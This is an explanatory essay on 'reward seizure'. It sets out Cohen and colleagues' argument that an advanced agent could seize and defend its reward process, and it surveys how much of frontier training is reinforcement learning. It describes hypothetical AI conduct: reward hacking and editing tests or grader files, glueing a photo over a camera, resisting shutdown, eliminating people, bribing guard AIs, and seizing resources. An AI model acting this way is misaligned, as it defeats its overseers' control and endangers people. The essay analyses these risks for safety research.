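# Are frontier AI agents moving toward the designs in which reward seizure is most plausible?

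## What is reward seizure, and which design features make it plausible?

Reward seizure is a hypothetical failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in which an agent takes control of the process that provides its reward, then defends that control against the people who run it. An agent here is a program that repeatedly chooses an action and observes what follows, and its reward is a number that scores how well it has done. The best-known argument that capable agents would behave this way dates from 2022. It concerns machines that are far more capable than any that existed then and that have certain other properties. A very capable AI system can lack those other properties, most of which developers settle when they choose how to train and run it.

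### Learning from reward and learning from examples

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes actions more likely when they led to a higher score. A dog that gets a treat for sitting soon sits more often, and the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* uses a similar example to introduce RL. The problem is hard because the learner does not know in advance which actions bring the reward. In 1933, the pathologist William Thompson considered an early version of it, asking how a doctor should assign two untested treatments to a population of patients so as to cure the most people. Treating each patient also gives the doctor information about which treatment works. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, two of the researchers behind the 2022 argument, start from Thompson's puzzle in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*.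 Their concern grows out of this puzzle, because an agent that has to find out where its reward comes from may find an answer that its designers did not have in mind.

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what appears in data. A phone keyboard offers "you" after "see" because people who typed "see" often typed "you" next. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in the same way from very large collections of text, predicting each word from all the words before it. Developers call this first stage pretraining. The later stages, called post-training, include RL, in which a grader (a program, another model or a person) assigns the score. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen described ChatGPT as a mixture that picks words that are plausible as human text while also trying to do well on a reward its developers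 supplied. Present-day systems combine the two in varying proportions.

### Hacking, tampering and seizure

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent, and a grader runs a set of tests on each program the agent writes. The agent could write a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers without solving the problem. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The agent could also edit the tests, or the file in which the grader records the result. This is reward tampering, which means interfering with the scoring process itself. In reward seizure, the agent would go further by gaining lasting control of the machine that runs the grader, holding the score at its maximum and keeping the engineers from restoring the original scoring process.

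Researchers draw these boundaries differently. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process, which excludes merely gaming a reward function. It distinguishes changing the function that computes the reward from corrupting the information that reaches the function. Its partly real example of the first is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves in the game, which a capable agent could use to set the score directly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses an older name for tampering, wireheading, and classes it as a subset of reward hacking. More importantly, the paper points out that the two need different remedies. Hacking calls for a reward that better captures the intent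 of the task. Tampering calls for a design in which the agent cannot get control of its reward signal, because improving the reward doesn't help if the agent can set it directly. Seizure would defeat both remedies, because the people who would apply them would have lost access.

The concern is older than capable language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described a board-game agent that tampers with the sensor counting its score. It singled out cases where a human is part of the reward loop, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. It also suggested that the problem may become more severe in agents that act over longer timescales. The 2022 argument added a reason to expect such behavior even from an agent whose reward was accurate throughout training.

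### From ambiguous reward to a defended camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts from an assumption that favors the designers. They have a magic box that displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is. The number is always right, so faulty measurement is not a problem. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent learns how its actions change the number and picks actions that raise it. Cohen said in the interview that any such goal, with or without a magic box, reaches the agent through some physical system, such as a camera or a feed of economic data, and that the agent can in principle interfere with that system.

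Now the agent has to work out what its reward depends on. One hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box. Another is that reward equals the number the camera sees. Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model, meaning far from the agent's own computation and close to it. Nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, so both models fit the whole history perfectly. In the terms of Bayes' rule, which prescribes how evidence should shift probabilities:

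P(camera | history) / P(box | history) = P(camera) / P(box) × P(history | camera) / P(history | box)

As long as the two numbers have always agreed, the last fraction equals 1, so no amount of accurate reward changes the ratio from its initial value. The agent cannot tell from its data whether reward represents the state of the world or the sending of the reward.

The agent can test this by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward it receives matches the number on the paper. The box model predicted the number on the box, so its probability falls to zero. Any experiment that separates the two numbers will have the same result, because the reward depends on what the camera records. The designers hoped the agent would settle on the box model, but the evidence can only favor the camera model.

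From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees. In the Oxford version, the agent gets reward when its camera detects a human smile. It glues a photograph of a smiling person onto the lens, and might then eliminate anyone who could remove it.

Cohen's interviewers asked why a machine clever enough to take over the world wouldn't just alter a line of its own code or fix one memory cell at the maximum, which would be far less trouble. Cohen replied that this alone would be a poor plan, since people would notice and shut the agent down, and the reward would stop. To keep its reward high, the agent must also protect itself from interference, and that protection has no natural stopping point. An agent that maximizes expected reward prefers a 1 − 10⁻⁷ chance of keeping its maximum reward to a 1 − 10⁻⁶ chance, and more energy can always make it slightly safer from asteroids,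 cosmic rays or meddling humans. Cohen and Hutter conclude that such an agent would compete with humanity for every joule of usable energy and, if it won, would leave none for people to survive on.

### The assumptions

All of this is deduction about an idealized agent; Cohen told Hear This Idea that the argument pushes uncertainty about the future into its assumptions. He listed six, which in plain words are these:

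1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen's illustration is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. Above a certain level of skill it has to work out, in the early rounds, what earns points.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so tests a doubtful point when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
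3. It has no overwhelming built-in bias toward the designers' preferred hypothesis. The box model may start somewhat ahead of the camera model, but not vastly ahead.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with the reward at stake.
5. Where the agent has a rich enough range of actions, some way of gaining the necessary power exists, and a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker one in a contest that can be won, such as a contest with humans over resources.

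Cohen does not treat these as certainties. He has designed an agent that violates the second, though he expects ordinary progress in RL to produce rational planners unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it.

The third assumption fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than "I am running on a computer on Earth, and I get reward when that computer records a win", and moving pawns gives the program hardly any way to test which is true. An agent whose work already requires a detailed model of computers, cameras and people is less protected by this difference in simplicity, because it can represent the second hypothesis with little added complexity. One interviewer proposed blocking the camera a few times during training and telling the agent, perhaps by pressing a button, that those rewards did not count. The camera model would still fit with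 a slightly more complicated rule, that reward is what the camera sees *unless the button is pressed*. Cohen thought it was worth investigating whether many such complications could make an agent disregard the camera model.

The fourth depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In Cohen's example, an agent that thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other, and cares only about its next five rewards, should not bother with a test. Roughly, the test is worth running when *p* × *g* × *m* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the camera model is right, *g* is the extra reward per step that control would then bring, *m* is the number of steps left and *c* is the reward given up to run the test. If *p* is 1%, *g* is 0.1 and *c* is 1, the agent needs more than 1,000 steps left. An agent with only fifty steps left would do better to skip the test and continue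 its work.

Cohen argues against relying on other AI systems as guards to defeat the sixth assumption, because guards built on the same plan would intervene in their own rewards if they could. The stronger agent could offer them maximum reward forever for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument is persuasive only if the guards are also reward maximizers. It gives no reason to think that a guard trained mainly by imitation would accept the offer.

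### Why imitation training is consequence-blind

Cohen and colleagues discuss ways to avoid the problem, including imitation learning and myopia (making an agent care only about the near future), but have concerns about both. Imitation is attractive because it gives a model no credit for the consequences of its outputs. janus (2023) uses the term "consequence-blind" for this in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post about large language models (LLMs).

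The reason lies in a training procedure called teacher forcing, which *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) defines. Take the sentence "The ship sank at dawn." The model sees "The" and must predict "ship"; it then sees "The ship" and must predict "sank". If it puts most of its probability on "sailed", training adjusts the model toward "sank" and the exercise goes on with the real text, "The ship sank". Training maximizes the sum

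log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + log P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …

in which every *w* is a word from the data. The model's own guesses never become the context for a later prediction. "Sailed" might have led to a sentence that was easier to finish, but the model would earn nothing for steering there, because the rest of the sentence existed before training began.

RL instead optimizes the expected reward over sequences of actions that the model itself produces. If an early action leads to a high score later, training makes that action more likely, even if it raised the score by influencing the grader.

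Caspar Oesterheld, commenting on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, gave a toy example of the difference. A model must predict two numbers in turn. If the first is 0, the second is also 0, but if the first is 1, the second follows a complicated rule. A model rewarded for making its second prediction easier would have an incentive to predict 0 too often for the first number. Under teacher forcing, the second prediction is based on the true first number rather than the model's answer, so this incentive doesn't exist.

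A language model can still look ahead. Predicting the next move in a chess game well may require working out the replies to it. Training also adjusts a model's early internal computations so that they help with later words, and Levine and co-authors (2024) tested for this by training models without that adjustment. On a synthetic task, they found clear evidence that ordinary training leads a model to compute features that don't help with the current word because they will help with later ones. These features help the model predict later words, but training still gives it no credit for changing which words come later.

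The protection has gaps, all of which janus acknowledges. A model that imitates people will imitate people who seek power, although the power then goes to the character in the text. Training data now include text that AI systems wrote, and that part of the data is not fully independent of the model's behavior, though it is unclear how much this matters. A consequence-blind training goal also does not guarantee that the model's own computation is consequence-blind. Some researchers also think that imitation alone cannot produce the most capable agents, which would give developers a reason to add RL.

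Cohen suggested in his interview that imitation is like RL for an agent so myopic that only the next reward counts. A developer who starts with imitation and then trains the agent to count rewards further ahead moves gradually toward the agent described in the 2022 argument.

### Five features to check

Five features of an agent's design largely determine how closely it fits the six assumptions. Each runs along a scale.

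| Feature | Assumptions it serves | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior shaped mainly by reward | 1 | The model only imitates human text | Nearly all of the agent's behavior comes from RL |
| Pursuit of the score itself | 3 | The agent does the task even when a shortcut to the score lies open | The agent works out what its grader rewards and does that, against its users' wishes |
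| Long optimization horizon | 4, 5 | Credit stops at the next answer | Credit reaches across months of activity |
| Reward that continues in deployment | 4 | Fixed parameters, and no score in view | The agent keeps learning from live reward |
| Explicit planning with enough reach | 2, 5, 6 | Learned responses inside a closed test environment | The agent compares plans and can act widely on the one it picks |

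The first feature matters because a model trained only to imitate learns to predict what people write, and a theory of where reward comes from doesn't help with that. Heavy RL across many unfamiliar tasks favors models that can quickly work out what earns points, the skill in Cohen's video-game example.

Whether an agent pursues the score is a separate question. Training with reward need not produce an agent that aims at reward, and some researchers deny that it generally does. Their view can be partly expressed in Cohen's terms. If he says that an agent believes reward comes from winning at chess, and a critic says that the agent simply wants to win at chess, he thinks they are describing the same thing. They then disagree only about how strongly training biases the agent toward the task, which is the third assumption. Evidence of reward-seeking, meaning that an agent acts on beliefs about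 what the grader rewards even against what users or developers want, would suggest that the bias is weak.

An agent's optimization horizon is how far into the future training rewards it for considering the consequences of its actions. In practice, this depends heavily on the episode, the set of actions that share one reward. The optimization horizon differs from the task horizon, which measures ability as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate. An agent could finish a week of programming work and have no incentive to affect anything that happens after the work is graded. Long optimization horizons make the fourth assumption more plausible through the inequality above. They also make the fifth more plausible, because a slow and resource-intensive route to power is worthwhile only for an agent with a long future in which to benefit from it.

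The magic-box story assumes that the agent still receives reward in deployment. If scoring ends before release and the model then runs with frozen weights (parameters that do not change in use), most of the worry fades, because there is no live reward to test or capture. Everitt and colleagues argue that tampering is most clearly possible where the agent learns while deployed, in the same environment that computes its reward, though they expect many of their results to carry over in some form to agents that train in one place and work in another. Continual learning, which changes a model's parameters from experience gathered in use, would bring back a live reward. Even with frozen weights, an agent that sees a running score during its work, and treats it as evidence about what it should be doing, has a reason to control that score for as long as the job lasts.

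Explicit planning means comparing possible actions by predicting their results before acting. An agent that doesn't plan might discover tampering by trial and error, but it would be hard to learn a takeover that way when humans are defending against it and an early mistake leads to a shutdown. Carrying out the plan also requires access to networks, money, other machines or people's trust. Cohen and Hutter single out planning and a long horizon when they suggest that policymakers might ban agents that plan over the long term, with extensive computation, in environments that include humans.

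Reward seizure requires an agent that pursues its score over a long horizon, a reward worth keeping, and the means to keep it. An agent that pursues its score only within a one-hour episode has a motive to edit the grader's file, but none to keep its owners from taking the file back the next day. An agent with a long horizon and a firm attachment to its assigned task might still gather power, but it would have no special interest in the grader. Less capable agents would not necessarily attempt smaller seizures. When an interviewer asked Cohen whether somewhat less advanced agents would do somewhat less drastic things, he doubted it, because an agent that cannot succeed at seizure will, if it maximizes long-run reward, avoid anything that looks bad enough to get it switched off.

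## How much of frontier training is now reinforcement learning?

Researchers cannot directly measure how much of a model's behavior comes from reward, so they usually compare the computing power a developer uses for RL with the amount it uses for pretraining. They count this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications in a training run. RL compute grew from roughly 1% of pretraining compute in late 2024 to about the same amount for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published a comparable figure. Pretraining also began improving quickly again in 2026, so RL's share may have stopped rising even if developers kept adding RL compute.

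### The first reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model, meaning a model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Such a model learns to make those steps useful through RL on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large gains over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to this training method, because o1 did not use much more training compute. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* estimates that the total training cost of the first reasoning models was about 1.01 times that of the models they started from.

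OpenAI's o3 followed in April 2025 with ten times as much compute as o1. OpenAI showed this on a chart of scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for high-school students, but did not explain what kind of compute it had measured. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that it must be RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with about 10,000 times less compute than o3. A model with so little total training compute would be very unlikely to score that well.

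Increases of this size were cheap because RL started so small. If pretraining costs 1 unit and RL costs *r*, the total is 1 + *r*, and RL's share of the total is *r* / (1 + *r*). Starting from 1%, each row below multiplies RL by ten:

| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total compute (pretraining = 1) | Growth in the total from the row above | RL's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | | 1% |
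| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times | 50% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times | 91% |

If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, two tenfold increases bring it level with pretraining and almost double total training compute. A third multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by almost ten.

### Epoch's 2025 estimate

Epoch AI tried in 2025 to work out where the leading models stood on this table. OpenAI had published no absolute figures, so Epoch began with DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that scored about as well as o1. R1's RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and used roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP. It cost about $1 million, or about 20% of what DeepSeek had spent pretraining the base model.

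Other reasoning models used far less RL. Nvidia reported 140,000 hours of chip time for the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch converts to around 10²³ FLOP, under 1% of the pretraining compute. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning went through 90 steps of RL, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem, or about 460 million tokens if each attempt is assumed to run to 10,000 tokens. By the standard rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the 14-billion-parameter model, less than 0.01% of pretraining. Both models had first learned to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, so their small RL stages are poor evidence about how much RL o1 or o3 used.

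Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending only a small amount on RL, but that companies were quickly scaling this up to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Epoch estimates that hundreds of millions of dollars would buy around 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest training runs at the time.

Epoch expected RL compute to catch up with the largest training runs by 2026. The gap, from 6 × 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP, was a factor of about 170, or 2.2 tenfold increases. Based on the jump between o1 and o3, Epoch assumed that developers would make one tenfold increase every three to five months, which would close the gap in seven to eleven months. After that, RL could grow only as fast as training compute in general, which was growing about fourfold a year at the time.

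### What xAI and Cursor claimed

xAI announced a model at parity sooner than that. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company wrote that it had used its cluster of 200,000 graphics processors to run RL "at pretraining scale", with over ten times more compute than before. The announcement contains no FLOP figure and no ratio. A chart from the launch video, which Ord reproduces, appears to show RL compute equal to pretraining compute. Stephanie Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported the increase as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, also claimed ten times more RL compute than any rival model, according to R&D World, but outsiders can't check that comparison without the rivals' figures.

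It is also unclear whether xAI meant equal numbers of operations or equal time on the same chips. RL keeps chips less busy than pretraining does. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining reaches 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed, and that RL reaches 5% to 20% (main text) or 1% to 10% (appendix). On those assumptions, an hour of RL performs somewhere between a seventh and half as many operations as an hour of pretraining. If xAI meant equal chip time, RL's share of the FLOP could therefore be well below 50%.

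Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, went further in February 2026. It reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had scaled RL 20 times further on the pretrained model it had used for Composer 1, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining the base model. Post-training can include imitation of examples as well as RL. If nearly all of it was RL, Composer 1's RL stage had already used at least 5% as much compute as pretraining. Outsiders can't convert these ratios into FLOP because Cursor did not name the base model. When Composer 1 came out, the programmer Simon Willison noted that a Cursor researcher had avoided direct questions about the base model.

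Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* identifies the base model as Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reports that 85% of the compute went to "additional training and RL". If the other 15% is Moonshot's pretraining, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Moonshot did. But the 85% isn't all RL. Cursor's training of Composer 2, which had the same base, included continued pretraining, which is next-word prediction.

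These ratios don't transfer directly to the largest laboratories. Cursor started from someone else's finished base model, so it could put its whole budget into the later stages of training. It is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, which will have to cover pretraining as well.

### What other developers disclose

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, publish more about RL, but often in units that don't show its share of training compute. According to Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, and the infrastructure behind Moonshot's Kimi models can run more than 10,000 task environments at once. Converting such counts into FLOP also requires the number of attempts per task and the length of each attempt. Patrick Wilhelm (2026),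 in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go*, asks that RL papers report total FLOP and how much went to model size, generating attempts, updating the model and scoring.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu used the filings to estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These figures don't separate RL from pretraining, and a developer might run hundreds of RL experiments that aren't counted in a released model's training compute.

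Most figures for the closed laboratories are outside estimates. Ord guessed in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably not far off. Two months later, Kourabi and Patel gave much lower numbers. They put post-training at likely under 5% of pretraining compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro and at around 5% for Alibaba's Qwen models. They thought Google had increased post-training for Gemini 3 but still lagged other laboratories. They don't explain how they arrived at these numbers, so the numbers deserve little more weight than Ord's guess. If they are right about Google, Epoch's forecast of convergence came true at xAI but not at Google.

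### Pretraining speeds up again

The new training information that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 concerns pretraining. Both companies released perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen (lower is better). OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives scores for the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes that developers use such scores to agree on limits. It does not report RL compute. Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that perplexity does not depend on the RL stage.

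OpenAI's curve shows how little pretraining changed while RL was growing. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score nearly the same. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. Kourabi and Patel similarly claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base. Because pretraining changed so little, any growth in RL raised its share of training.

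Pretraining progress sped up early in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times faster. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI concedes that it measured perplexity on a small amount of text. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and compute investments. Better algorithms could lower perplexity without more compute, so the curve doesn't prove that RL's share of compute fell. But stalled pretraining is no longer a reason for developers to put all their extra compute into RL.

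Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If this limit covers RL as well as pretraining, the RL stage of most of these models stayed below the scale that Epoch had associated with Amodei's "hundreds of millions". The limit doesn't determine RL's share of a model's compute, which could be 10% or 90%.

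### An industry that sells practice tasks

Spending on RL tasks is further evidence of RL's growth. Pretraining could draw on the internet, but RL needs tasks whose results can be scored, and someone has to build most of them. An RL environment is a simulated workplace that provides such tasks. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a vendor that clones PowerPoint and hires consultants and designers to write a rubric for judging slides. The model then repeatedly makes slide decks in the clone and learns from the scores.

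Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies that had formed to sell RL environments by January 2026. A copy of a website often cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds of them, which implies that it spent several million dollars or more. They believed Anthropic was working with over a dozen vendors. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies sell Chinese laboratories roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, only part of which is RL environments.

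Coding environments are in the highest demand, and making them is partly automated. One public pipeline that Kourabi and Patel describe starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and keeps those with clear descriptions and their own tests. It then runs each test before and after the human fix. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the fix, every failing test passes after it, and nothing that worked before breaks. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes.

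Spending on environments doesn't translate directly into compute, because a laboratory can reuse a cloned website for years and a model can attempt a single hard task thousands of times. The spending does suggest that developers expected to keep running a lot of RL.

### Ord's scaling result

Whether developers will push RL far beyond parity depends on how much another tenfold increase in RL compute would improve their models. Ord infers that the improvement would be small from the two charts OpenAI published with o1. One plots AIME scores against RL compute, and the other plots them against inference compute, the computing used each time the model answers, which rises as the model thinks for longer. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and span a factor of 100.

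Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At roughly 30 points per tenfold increase in inference and 15 points per tenfold increase in RL, matching the gain from *k* times as much inference takes *k*² times as much RL. For *k* = 100, this gives Ord's figure of 10,000.

Ord's factor of 10,000 is best read as a round power of ten, since his own numbers imply a little less. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point rise takes about 4,300 times more RL. OpenAI's later chart for o1 and o3 shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies a factor of about 7,400 for 60 points.

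He also checked the pattern against released models. If ten times more RL improves scores as much as about three times more inference (3² is close to 10), then o3, with ten times o1's RL, should match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and OpenAI's comparison shows that it does. GPT-5 needs about a third of o3's tokens on two other tests, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL. But OpenAI has not said how much RL GPT-5 received, so this check partly relies on the pattern it is meant to confirm.

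The result looks worse in Ord's comparison with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier studies found that matching one step takes roughly 1,000 times more inference, and squaring that gives 1,000,000 times more RL. Ord estimates that developers had already increased RL by that much by November 2025 while at most doubling total training compute, because RL began from almost nothing. Another increase of that size would multiply total training compute by a million, which at Grok 4's scale means replacing every processor in xAI's data center with five new data centers of the same size. Ord expected that 10 or 100 times more RL might bring another jump or two in reasoning, and that further gains would then require large increases in total compute.

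### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) accepts much of this and agrees that, for problems a model can already solve with enough thinking, extra inference often looks like a better use of compute than extra RL. It objects to treating 10,000 as a dependable number, because the estimate comes from slopes drawn through a few points on a chart whose axis had no numbers, and because scaling trends are sensitive to details that outsiders can't see. The objection about the axis is weaker, since OpenAI later published a version of the chart with relative compute marked, and it confirms the factor of 100. The small number of data points remains a problem.

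Epoch's stronger objection is that RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. In a study of RL scaling at much smaller sizes, one algorithm improved scores more than twice as steeply as another on comparable tests. If the RL slope in Ord's formula doubled, scaling RL would improve scores as fast as scaling inference, and the 10,000 would drop to 100. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on RL when it was a small part of its costs, and developers have since built better and more varied tasks. However, Epoch has no measurement of the current slope at any frontier laboratory, so its objection weakens Ord's number but doesn't replace it.

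The two also disagree about how long inference will stay expensive. Epoch compared the tokens needed to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell to about a third in eight months. Falling costs make it easier for developers to profit from RL that teaches a model to think for longer.

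Small-scale experiments on dividing a fixed training budget between pretraining and RL imply different splits at very large budgets. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to small models and found that pretraining was the better use of a low budget, but that the best share for RL grew as the budget rose. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) found that pretraining should always get the largest share, and that the best share for RL first rose with the budget and then fell. Neither is a good guide to a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the second result is a reason not to assume that RL's share will keep rising.

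### Share of compute and share of influence

Even an exact figure for RL's share of compute would be only a rough guide to how much reward had shaped a model. Pretraining corrects the model at nearly every token, whereas in RL the model first has to generate attempts, often many for each problem. Kourabi and Patel describe RL workloads as mostly inference. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, and the model gets new information only from their scores.

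In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimated how much new information pretraining and reinforcement learning each supply. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or the answers to 16 yes-or-no questions. A partly trained model can already infer most of that information from context, so for most of pretraining it learns at most about 3 bits per token. As a check, Ord noted that GPT-4's parameters can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits and that it trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also gives about 3 bits per token.

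A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit per attempt. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the score carries

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, which is 1 when *p* is one half, 0.47 when *p* is 90%, and 0.08 when *p* is 99%. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem in its first version, so RL on such problems provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For the longer programming tasks that developers now want agents to do, Ord estimates more than a million tokens per attempt.

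Suppose a developer runs 10¹³ tokens through pretraining and another 10¹³ through RL, with attempts of 10,000 tokens each. RL then uses roughly half of the compute. Pretraining provides up to 3 × 10¹³ bits of information, while RL provides up to 10⁹, or one bit per attempt, a ratio of 30,000 to 1. With attempts of a million tokens, the ratio is 3 million to 1. Longer tasks can therefore raise RL's share of compute while the model learns less from each unit of that compute.

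Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than the limit from either method. Graders can award partial credit, which raises the limit for RL. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether a program passes its tests is what the developer wants the model to learn, while much of the information in internet text concerns things like the wording of a hasty comment. And although 10⁷ bits is a small fraction of 3 × 10¹³, it could be plenty to push a model toward one of a few ways of behaving that it had already learned from human text.

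Capability scores are a good reason not to dismiss RL for supplying little information. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan compared perplexity with Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4o and o1 both have a log-perplexity of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on the index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5, which Ord says OpenAI gave ten times more pretraining, has a better log-perplexity of 0.876 but scores only 137. If Ord is right that the first reasoning models cost about 1% extra, RL raised o1's score more with that 1% than a tenfold increase in pretraining raised GPT-4.5's. Much of o1's gain came from longer thinking when answering, which RL had taught it to use well.

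Pachocki describes RL as one of several ways to draw out abilities that pretraining has already created, and some researchers argue that RL adds little new ability. Epoch AI disagrees in part, since RL has let models complete tasks that they couldn't complete before, however long they thought. These comparisons concern what a model can do, so they can't show whether more RL changes what the model pursues.

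### Copying a model that RL has shaped

Developers can also get some of the benefits of RL through distillation, by training a model to imitate the outputs of another that has already gone through expensive RL. Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning did well with so little RL because Nvidia trained the first on reasoning written by R1, and Microsoft trained the second on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. Epoch AI expects distillation to keep lowering the cost of any given level of ability, though it notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in general use.

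By 2026 the practice was common enough to cause disputes. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. They suggest that such copying may have reduced the number of experiments MiniMax needed to find out what worked, which would explain why it spent a larger fraction of its research budget on final training runs. Z.ai's ratio doesn't fit this explanation, and three companies are too few to test it.

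Cursor uses a form of distillation within its RL stage. A single score at the end of a long attempt is a weak signal because one bad step among hundreds barely changes it. TechTalks' *How Cursor's Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) describes how Cursor adds a correction at the point of the mistake. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training system inserts a short hint there, such as a list of the available tools. i-SCOOP explains that training then moves the model's response without the hint toward its response with the hint. This part of training is imitation, although Cursor includes it in its RL stage, and it gives the model no credit for anything later in the attempt.

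RL's share of training compute can therefore overstate or understate how much RL shaped a model. Some of what developers count as RL is imitation. A distilled student may have had almost no RL of its own but still copies reasoning that a grader rewarded in its teacher.

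## Do models trained with more reinforcement learning pursue the score itself?

A model that scores well throughout RL may have learned to do its tasks, or it may have learned to work out what its grader checks and supply that. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards exactly what the developer wanted, so high scores alone can't distinguish them. Researchers were arguing about which kind RL tends to produce years before anyone could test it.

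### Turner's objection

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that RL doesn't generally produce agents that aim at reward. He was writing about policy-gradient algorithms, the kind developers usually apply to language models. These algorithms make whatever computations led to a high score stronger in similar situations, even if those computations have nothing to do with reward.

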